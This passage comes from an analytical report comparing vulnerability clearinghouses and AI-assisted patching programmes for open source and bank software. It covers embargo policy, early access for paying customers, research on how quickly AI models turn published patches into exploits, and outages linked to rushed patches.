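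A short embargo is the best compromise when a patch is nearly ready, and the Linux distributions' list shows that it can work. Embargoes there averaged 8.6 days in the first ten months of 2026, and the longest lasted 58, according to Openwall, the security project that hosts the list. Projects had usually finished or nearly finished their fixes before they contacted the list, so the average leaves out much of the time spent preparing them. An embargo that begins when Akrites first receives a report would normally have to be longer.

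### The planned September opening

In August, Robinson expected Akrites' platform to "go live" and begin accepting automated reports in September. His team had a first draft of the tools, based on VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 to coordinate vulnerability reports. Akrites added language models that remove duplicates and help write patches.

Experts from member companies were about to try to break into the platform and audit its security. This was sensible because a database of unpatched flaws in widely used software would be extremely valuable to an attacker. The team also planned to test the system with both real and made-up reports before opening it. Akrites intends to publish the finished platform as open source, so other groups could run their own copies.

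It is unclear whether the platform opened on schedule or how many reports it has handled since. The "thousands of reports" came from the first two months, before automated reporting was due to begin. Robinson didn't say how many led to a patch, so the figure is better evidence of demand for a clearinghouse than of its results.

### OSERA and the banks' old Java versions

The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) deals with the pinned versions that Akrites mostly doesn't cover. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a Linux Foundation forum for the financial industry, announced the alliance in June. The software company Moderne leads the work, and the members include Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada and TD Bank Group.

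These firms use many of the same old libraries, so they share the cost of backporting fixes and all install the result. A tool called Risk Navigator lets them decide together which flaws to fix first. OSERA also uses common names for its packages, in the style of VEX advisories, which should help keep scanners from flagging repaired packages as vulnerable.

Before the announcement, OSERA ran a pilot that backported fixes to old versions of four important Java frameworks. It first released the widely used, high-risk versions to members through a private repository. Three banks tested the whole process, from the shared repository to their own systems, without having to change their programming tools. This is better evidence than a list of supporters, since it shows that competing banks can install the same repaired package. But four frameworks are a tiny part of what a large bank runs, and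 the results published in June didn't measure how much time or money the banks saved.

When an upstream project can't take a fix, OSERA maintains a public fork that includes it. A company outside the alliance could then use the repaired old version. Lightwell promises to contribute fixes upstream, but that doesn't guarantee outsiders the same access.

Vendors maintain each backport under contract for 12 or 24 months. Business applications often run much longer, so a bank might need to extend the contract several times. But the bank at least knows when it has to upgrade or find more money, whereas it might put off upgrading indefinitely if support were open-ended.

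### How the schemes feed into Akrites

Lightwell, Athena and OSERA are all supposed to send their findings to Akrites, which then works with the upstream project. Maintainers would deal with one team instead of four, and a fix that began with a paying customer could reach everyone else.

Suppose Citi finds a flaw in a Java library and reports it to Lightwell. JPMorganChase finds the same flaw and reports it to Athena, and Goldman Sachs reports it to OSERA. Red Hat, Chainguard and OSERA's engineers might each write a patch before anyone at Akrites notices that the three reports match. Akrites would still save the maintainer from reading all three, but the engineers would already have duplicated each other's work. The three groups of customers might also have installed different fixes, and at most one is likely to match what the maintainer accepts.

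The schemes could avoid this by telling Akrites about a flaw as soon as they confirm it, before they write a patch. But more people would then know about the flaw during the embargo, and the practice would be hard to reconcile with Akrites' rule that every report needs a patch. They could instead share only enough to detect a match, such as the file and function containing the flaw, but even that would help an attacker who got hold of it.

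The main weakness of having so many clearinghouses is that they can duplicate each other's work. Each one reduces duplication among its own members, but banks often belong to several, and their findings can enter the system by different routes. Máirín Duffy of Red Hat is more favorable and sees "every effort as additive" because each group brings a different perspective. She has a point about repairs, since Akrites works on current versions and OSERA on old ones. The overlap between Lightwell and Athena is harder to justify, because both sell early repairs to large companies.

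### Gold Eagle

The US government announced its own program, Gold Eagle, in July. The White House promised a system to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". The program is supposed to create a clearinghouse for open source software and for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the Department of Defense are to take part, along with private companies.

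In early September, Infosecurity Magazine still described the clearinghouse as something the program would produce, and its progress since then is unclear. The White House said Gold Eagle would rely on the government's existing authorities and resources. That could help it start quickly, but it suggests the agencies would have to find staff within their current budgets.

A government clearinghouse could warn thousands of utilities and local bodies that don't belong to any industry coalition, which the other clearinghouses can't easily do. It would also have to win the trust of people who report flaws, who will want to know whether military or intelligence agencies can see an unpatched flaw and whether they may use it before the maintainers fix it. Akrites has promised to coordinate with government efforts, and it will need to agree on clear rules about this with the government clearinghouse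 before they exchange unpublished flaws.

### NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA's alliance, introduced in July, is broader and much less defined. More than 100 partners have agreed to develop open AI models and tools for defense. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the attack on Hugging Face to argue for open models. Closed AI tools blocked requests to analyze the intrusion because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open model, GLM 5.2, to examine more than 17,000 actions. That is a good argument for having open models available, though NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also benefits when more companies run their own models. The alliance's first project is a proposed set of guidelines for sharing lessons from security incidents involving AI agents. Robinson admitted he was still waiting for NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation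 to work out the alliance's purpose.

### Garrity's doubt and Robinson's answer

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who examined Anthropic's ledger, was skeptical of all these projects. He told Infosecurity Magazine that handling disclosure at scale is far harder than starting a community project and publicizing it. He said the proof would be public evidence of disclosures and of how well researchers can report flaws. VulnCheck had not joined any of the projects.

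Robinson replied that the industry now has the tools, the willpower and the experts. He said OpenSSF had wanted something like Akrites five years earlier but hadn't made it a priority. His team had designed the system to handle tens of thousands of reports and produce anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred patches a day.

Even the low end of Robinson's range would be a big change. Maintainers fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported between April and early November, or about three a day. The Linux distributions' list handled 139 reports in ten months, and Akrites could produce that many patches in a day if it reached the upper part of the range. If Akrites then used the existing list, as Coopersmith hopes, the list's members would have to prepare and test far more packages than they do now.

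Whether maintainers could keep up depends on how the patches are distributed. If Akrites spread 100 patches a day evenly across 1,000 projects, each project would get one every ten days, which many teams could manage. If half of them went to the 20 most popular projects, each would get two or three a day. The second pattern is more likely because companies scan the libraries they all use. Akrites could send patches to those projects more slowly, but then its own queue would grow, as Anthropic's has.

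Garrity's test is therefore fair, but counting disclosures wouldn't be enough. Akrites' founders said they would measure success by how many patches users install, not how many they publish. This is the right goal, though much harder to measure, because Akrites can see when a maintainer accepts a patch but not when a bank installs it. JPMorganChase and Citi could help by reporting how long they take to install each fix that comes through Akrites.

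Robinson worries that companies will lose interest. He said that after emergencies such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two severe flaws in widely used open source software, everyone "got scared, got together and fixed things" and then moved on. Akrites relies on engineers lent by its members, so it would quickly lose capacity if those companies moved on again.

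## How the approaches compare

Google AI Threat Defense and Lightwell launched close together, but they mostly repair different code, so they compete less than they appear to. They also differ in who gets a fix first, which matters because attackers can now use AI to turn a published fix into an attack within hours.

| Program | Code covered | Steps handled | Who writes the fix | Who approves it | Who pays | Who gets it first | Public results |
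|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Threat Defense | The customer's own code and cloud systems | Finding, ranking, repair, monitoring | CodeMender | The customer's developers | The customer | The customer | One bank's detection times; none for the whole platform |
| Lightwell | Open source components, including old versions | Triage, repair, delivery, disclosure | Red Hat's engineers and AI tools | Red Hat; later the upstream maintainers | Subscribers | Subscribers | More than 400 flaws fixed in unnamed Java libraries |
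| Glasswing | Members' products and open source code | Finding, checking, reporting | Members or upstream maintainers | Whoever owns or maintains the code | Members, after free credits from Anthropic | Users of the repaired product or project | 629 of 5,087 reported open source flaws patched |
| Daybreak | The customer's own code and some open source projects | Finding, checking, repair | Codex Security; researchers for open source | The customer's developers or upstream maintainers | Customers, some with a subsidy from OpenAI | The customer; for open source, everyone | More than 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed |
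| Continuum | The customer's own code | Finding, ranking, temporary measures, repair | Continuum's AI | The customer, who can automate some decisions | The customer | The customer | Almost none from customers |
| Athena | Open source packages that members use | Triage, repair, blocking rules, disclosure | Chainguard | Chainguard; later the upstream maintainers | Chainguard's customers, and finders who set conditions | Members | More than 2,000 patches by late June |
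| Akrites | Current versions of open source projects | Triage, repair, disclosure | The finder, with help from members' engineers | Upstream maintainers | Member companies and Alpha-Omega | Everyone, when the project releases it | Thousands of reports; no count of patches |

Most of these programs leave the user to install the lasting fix. The results are also hard to compare, because a patch that Chainguard builds for Athena's members counts the same as one that a maintainer releases to everyone, but protects fewer people.

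Upstream maintainers can accept or refuse a patch, but they have little say in how the programs are run. *Patching the Commons*, an unsigned comparison of Lightwell, Athena, Akrites and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, found that none of the four gives open source projects real power in its governance. Projects do have some influence, since Patch the Planet agrees on priorities with them and Akrites follows their embargo policies.

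Akrites' role as "maintainer of last resort" has caused particular resentment. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, accepted that companies may need to maintain their own repaired versions, but called it "incredibly hostile" for Akrites to appoint itself to that role. An attacker known as Jia Tan became a co-maintainer of the compression tool xz partly through a campaign of complaints that it was poorly maintained. Akrites limits the role to packages with no active maintainer, which answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide when a project counts as abandoned.

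### One flaw, three routes

Suppose a bank's loan website uses an old Java library to read spreadsheets that customers upload. The bank uses version 3.2, while the current version is 6.1. Both versions contain an unreported flaw that lets an attacker read private files on the bank's server by uploading a specially prepared spreadsheet. This example is invented, but many companies are in a similar position. Chainguard, which sells repaired Java packages, counted 143 unpatched CVEs across 79 projects for the last release of Spring Boot 2.7, which reached end of life in November 2023.

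With Google's platform, the bank may not notice the flaw at first, because Wiz's routine scan looks for components with known vulnerabilities and nobody knows about this one yet. The Red Agent might find it by attacking the upload page, or the bank could download the library's source code and have CodeMender scan it. Once the bank knows about the flaw, Wiz can show that it is urgent because anyone can reach the upload page and the server behind it holds loan applications.

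CodeMender could then change the bank's own code to reject dangerous spreadsheets before they reach the library. This would be quick, but it might not block every way of triggering the flaw. CodeMender could instead repair the library, but the bank would then have to maintain an altered copy. Upgrading wouldn't help yet, because version 6.1 has the same flaw. The bank's developers would have to approve and install either change, and the bank would have to tell the maintainers itself for other users to get a fix.

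With Lightwell, the bank would report the flaw to Red Hat through the Clearinghouse and get back a repaired version 3.2. It wouldn't have to maintain the repaired library or negotiate with the maintainers. But it would still have to find the flaw or wait for Red Hat to find it, work out which of its applications were most exposed, and test and install the package. A bank with only the cheaper Network subscription would depend on Red Hat deciding the flaw was a high priority. Red Hat would submit a fix for version 6.1 upstream, but a company using 3.2 without a subscription would get no fix it could install.

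With Akrites, the bank would have to submit a patch along with its report. Akrites would check both, look for duplicates and offer the patch to the maintainers, who might release it free to everyone as version 6.2. But the bank would still be running 3.2 and would have to backport the patch or go through a difficult upgrade. Until it did either, it would be in more danger than before, because attackers could compare 6.1 with 6.2 and find the flaw, which 3.2 shares.

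Even the best upstream fix can therefore temporarily make things worse for companies running old versions. This is the strongest practical reason for Lightwell and OSERA to exist alongside Akrites, and for all three to prepare their fixes before the maintainers publish.

### Using Google's and IBM's products together

The bank could use Wiz to decide where to act first and Lightwell to get the repaired library. Suppose it has 200 applications that contain version 3.2, but only 12 accept files from outside the bank. Wiz could identify those 12, and the bank could install Red Hat's package there first and handle the other 188 on its normal testing schedule. The Red Agent could then attack the repaired upload page to see whether the fix worked. CodeMender would still be useful for the bank's own code, which Lightwell doesn't cover.

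At least one bank, Morgan Stanley, already works with both companies, though it is unclear whether it uses their products on the same applications.

The technology partners that IBM named for Lightwell in July included Amazon and Microsoft but not Google, so a customer using both would probably have to make its own connection between Lightwell and Wiz. It would also have to check that Wiz recognizes Red Hat's repaired packages and doesn't keep reporting them as vulnerable.

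Google Cloud tells customers to update their dependencies regularly, so that each security update is a small change and less likely to break anything, while Lightwell makes it easier to stay on an old version. A sensible compromise for a bank is to use Lightwell for applications it will soon retire or can't yet upgrade, and to follow Google's advice for the rest. If the bank used Lightwell to avoid upgrading altogether, it would depend more on Red Hat every year, because each new library release would make an eventual upgrade harder.

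### How quickly AI turns a patch into an exploit

Comparing old and new code to find a flaw used to take skilled people days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI has shortened this time. They gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox, and it produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Firefox users would have waited 18 days for the release containing that patch.

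The model also succeeded with eight of 21 Windows patches, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The Firefox test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, so a real attacker would have had more work to do. Xiao and colleagues also noted that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Models that anyone can download are catching up with Mythos, so restricting access to it doesn't solve the problem. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing.

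The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts against Chrome failed. So a published patch gives an attacker a large head start but doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

Other products leave attackers much more time. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used publicly available models to study fixes in the Linux kernel, which Android phones use. From 152 candidate CVEs, they produced 17 working exploits for Android. The fixes for those 17 flaws took a median of 181 days to get from the Linux project to Google's Pixel phones. Only three of the 17 appeared in Android's security bulletins, which suggests that a fix can be public for months without the people responsible for a product realizing they need it.

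There are signs of this outside the laboratory too. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported in November that Google had found an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits. The discovery doesn't show how often the tool works against real targets.

### Who should get a fix first

Athena and Lightwell give their customers patched packages before the flaws become public. *Security and Vendor response*, Saini's comparison for the industry group OpenUK, calls the reasoning behind this "not obviously wrong". If attackers can turn a public patch into an exploit within hours, a bank that installs the fix before publication avoids the most dangerous period.

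Secrecy also makes attacks harder if nobody else has found the flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an AI agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 vulnerabilities when it had their public descriptions, and only one (7%) without them. Current models are far more capable, so the gap may be smaller now, but attackers can still learn where to look from a description.

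Developers made related arguments when Corbet questioned Akrites' secrecy. One replied that once a project has fixed its easy flaws, finding more takes someone who knows the code and can guide the model. Another thought a private period was useful because it let maintainers look for similar mistakes before attackers did. Both arguments support keeping a flaw secret while someone prepares the fix, but they give less support for sharing a finished fix with some people before others.

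Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library called cohttp, doubts that even the preparation period is safe. In August he posted a proposed security fix publicly for other developers to review. Within about ten minutes, his web server was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He also found that his own AI agent could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) drew wider attention to the case and quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought discovery this fast seemed incompatible with current embargo practices.

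The ten-minute figure shows how dangerous it is to develop a fix in public, but not that private embargoes fail, because the requests came after Madhavapeddy had posted the patch. His experiment with the agent is more worrying, since a stray remark or an odd code change might give an attacker the same rough idea. But he maintained the library and knew which part to search, which an outsider might not.

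The main objection to early access is that everyone else stays exposed while paying customers install the fix. Early access can also increase the danger to non-subscribers, because any subscriber could leak the repaired package. If each of 300 subscribers had a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of leaking a particular fix, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. With only the 11 early adopters, it would be about 1%.

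An attacker could also get early patches by becoming a customer. Since June, Broadcom, which owns the Java framework Spring, has given paying customers some security patches through a private repository before other users get them. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers*, Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero criticized Broadcom for this and said he expected attackers to subscribe unless it checked its customers' identities carefully. Lightwell's price of about $1 million a year would keep out most criminals, but a hostile government could afford it or break into a subscriber's systems.

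Lightwell's packages may be especially useful to attackers looking for the flaws they fix. PentesterLab (2026) pointed out that a small, clean patch can give an attacker unusually precise information about a flaw. The narrow patches described in Red Hat's *Remediated repository version suffixes* suit a bank because fewer changes mean less can break, but they also leave an attacker no unrelated changes to sort through.

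Chainguard's *Follow the money* defends Athena's version of early access. Finders can submit flaws for free if they don't mind whom Chainguard tells or when. Those who want an embargo have to pay, partly because Chainguard may then have a finished fix that it can't give to its own customers. Network companies get advance notice for free and can block attacks on hospitals or water plants that could never install a patch in time. This benefits organizations outside Athena, although the network companies may charge for the protection.

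The same article claims that "nobody is ever less protected because someone else paid". This contradicts Chainguard's explanation of why it charges for embargoes. If the finder had set no conditions, other customers could have received the fix as soon as it was ready. Chainguard's best defense is that a finder who couldn't get an embargo would take the flaw to another clearinghouse or keep quiet about it. That may justify accepting the embargo, but other customers still wait longer because of it.

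Early access also works best for customers who install patches quickly, but some of Lightwell's customers may need six to nine months. A bank that slow would still be unprotected when the flaw became public after a 30-day head start, but a nine-month head start would be far too long for everyone else. Beardsley accepts short delays mainly for online services that the vendor patches itself and products that update automatically within hours, and a bank's old Java applications are nearly the opposite of these.

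Some open source projects are shortening or abandoning embargoes. The desktop project GNOME cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported on or after August 1, because most maintainers who fixed a flaw during the embargo did so in the first 30 days. The maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, had rejected embargoes by June 2025. Brockmeier (2025) linked this decision to the many organizations that use such software without helping to sustain it.

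On balance, the evidence supports keeping a flaw private until a tested fix is ready, then releasing the fix to everyone as quickly as possible. Ament and colleagues also advised keeping fixes private until they are ready to deploy. A further head start for paying customers is harder to justify, and how much harm it does depends mostly on its length. Two days would do little harm if the customers used them well, but two months would leave other users exposed throughout. Saini found that no vendor published how long members had a repaired build before the public project received the fix. Red Hat and Chainguard could publish an average time without identifying any flaw.

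### Fast patching and the November outages

Installing every fix immediately has its own risks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), a November 2026 Associated Press report, described technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. But the report noted that organizations were racing to patch flaws found with AI, and that this could itself cause failures.

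The NSA case, a three-day disruption of the agency's internal network for classified messages, has the clearest connection to patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patches related to the programming language PHP, after which some systems did not restart as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cited several other sources who gave the same cause. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include patching.

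Even this case doesn't show that AI caused an outage. An earlier report, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), said it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks had also linked outages to rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. That makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't establish a common cause.

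A bank has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of a break-in. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million outage, and two weeks of testing would cut that to 0.2%. Testing would then save $90,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $20 million, the bank should test for two weeks only if the delay raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.45 percentage points ($90,000 ÷ $20 million). These figures are invented, but they show why the decision should differ from one flaw to another.

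For most flaws, testing first is probably right. Google puts the share of flaws that are exploited at one in 431 (0.23%), and even a flaw that attackers use somewhere may never threaten this bank. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the bank's vulnerable server is on the internet, the chance of a break-in could be many times higher, and two weeks would be too long to wait. A ranking like Wiz's is therefore valuable even to a company that can get every patch it needs. Patching quickly will be the better choice more often if AI lets attackers exploit a larger share of published flaws.

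Companies can also reduce the risk of an outage without waiting weeks. Google Cloud recommends canary deployments, in which a company installs an update on a few machines first and keeps a quick way to undo it. A bank with 100 similar servers might start with two. If they failed to restart, as some of the NSA's systems did, the other 98 would keep working.

Installing updates in stages still gives attackers some time. Xiao and colleagues noted that Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a customer's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update. A blocking rule can cover part of this gap, and IBM says its partners will be able to update network rules when Red Hat releases a fix. Such rules are even more important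 for medical devices and industrial control systems, which operators can often patch only during fixed maintenance periods.
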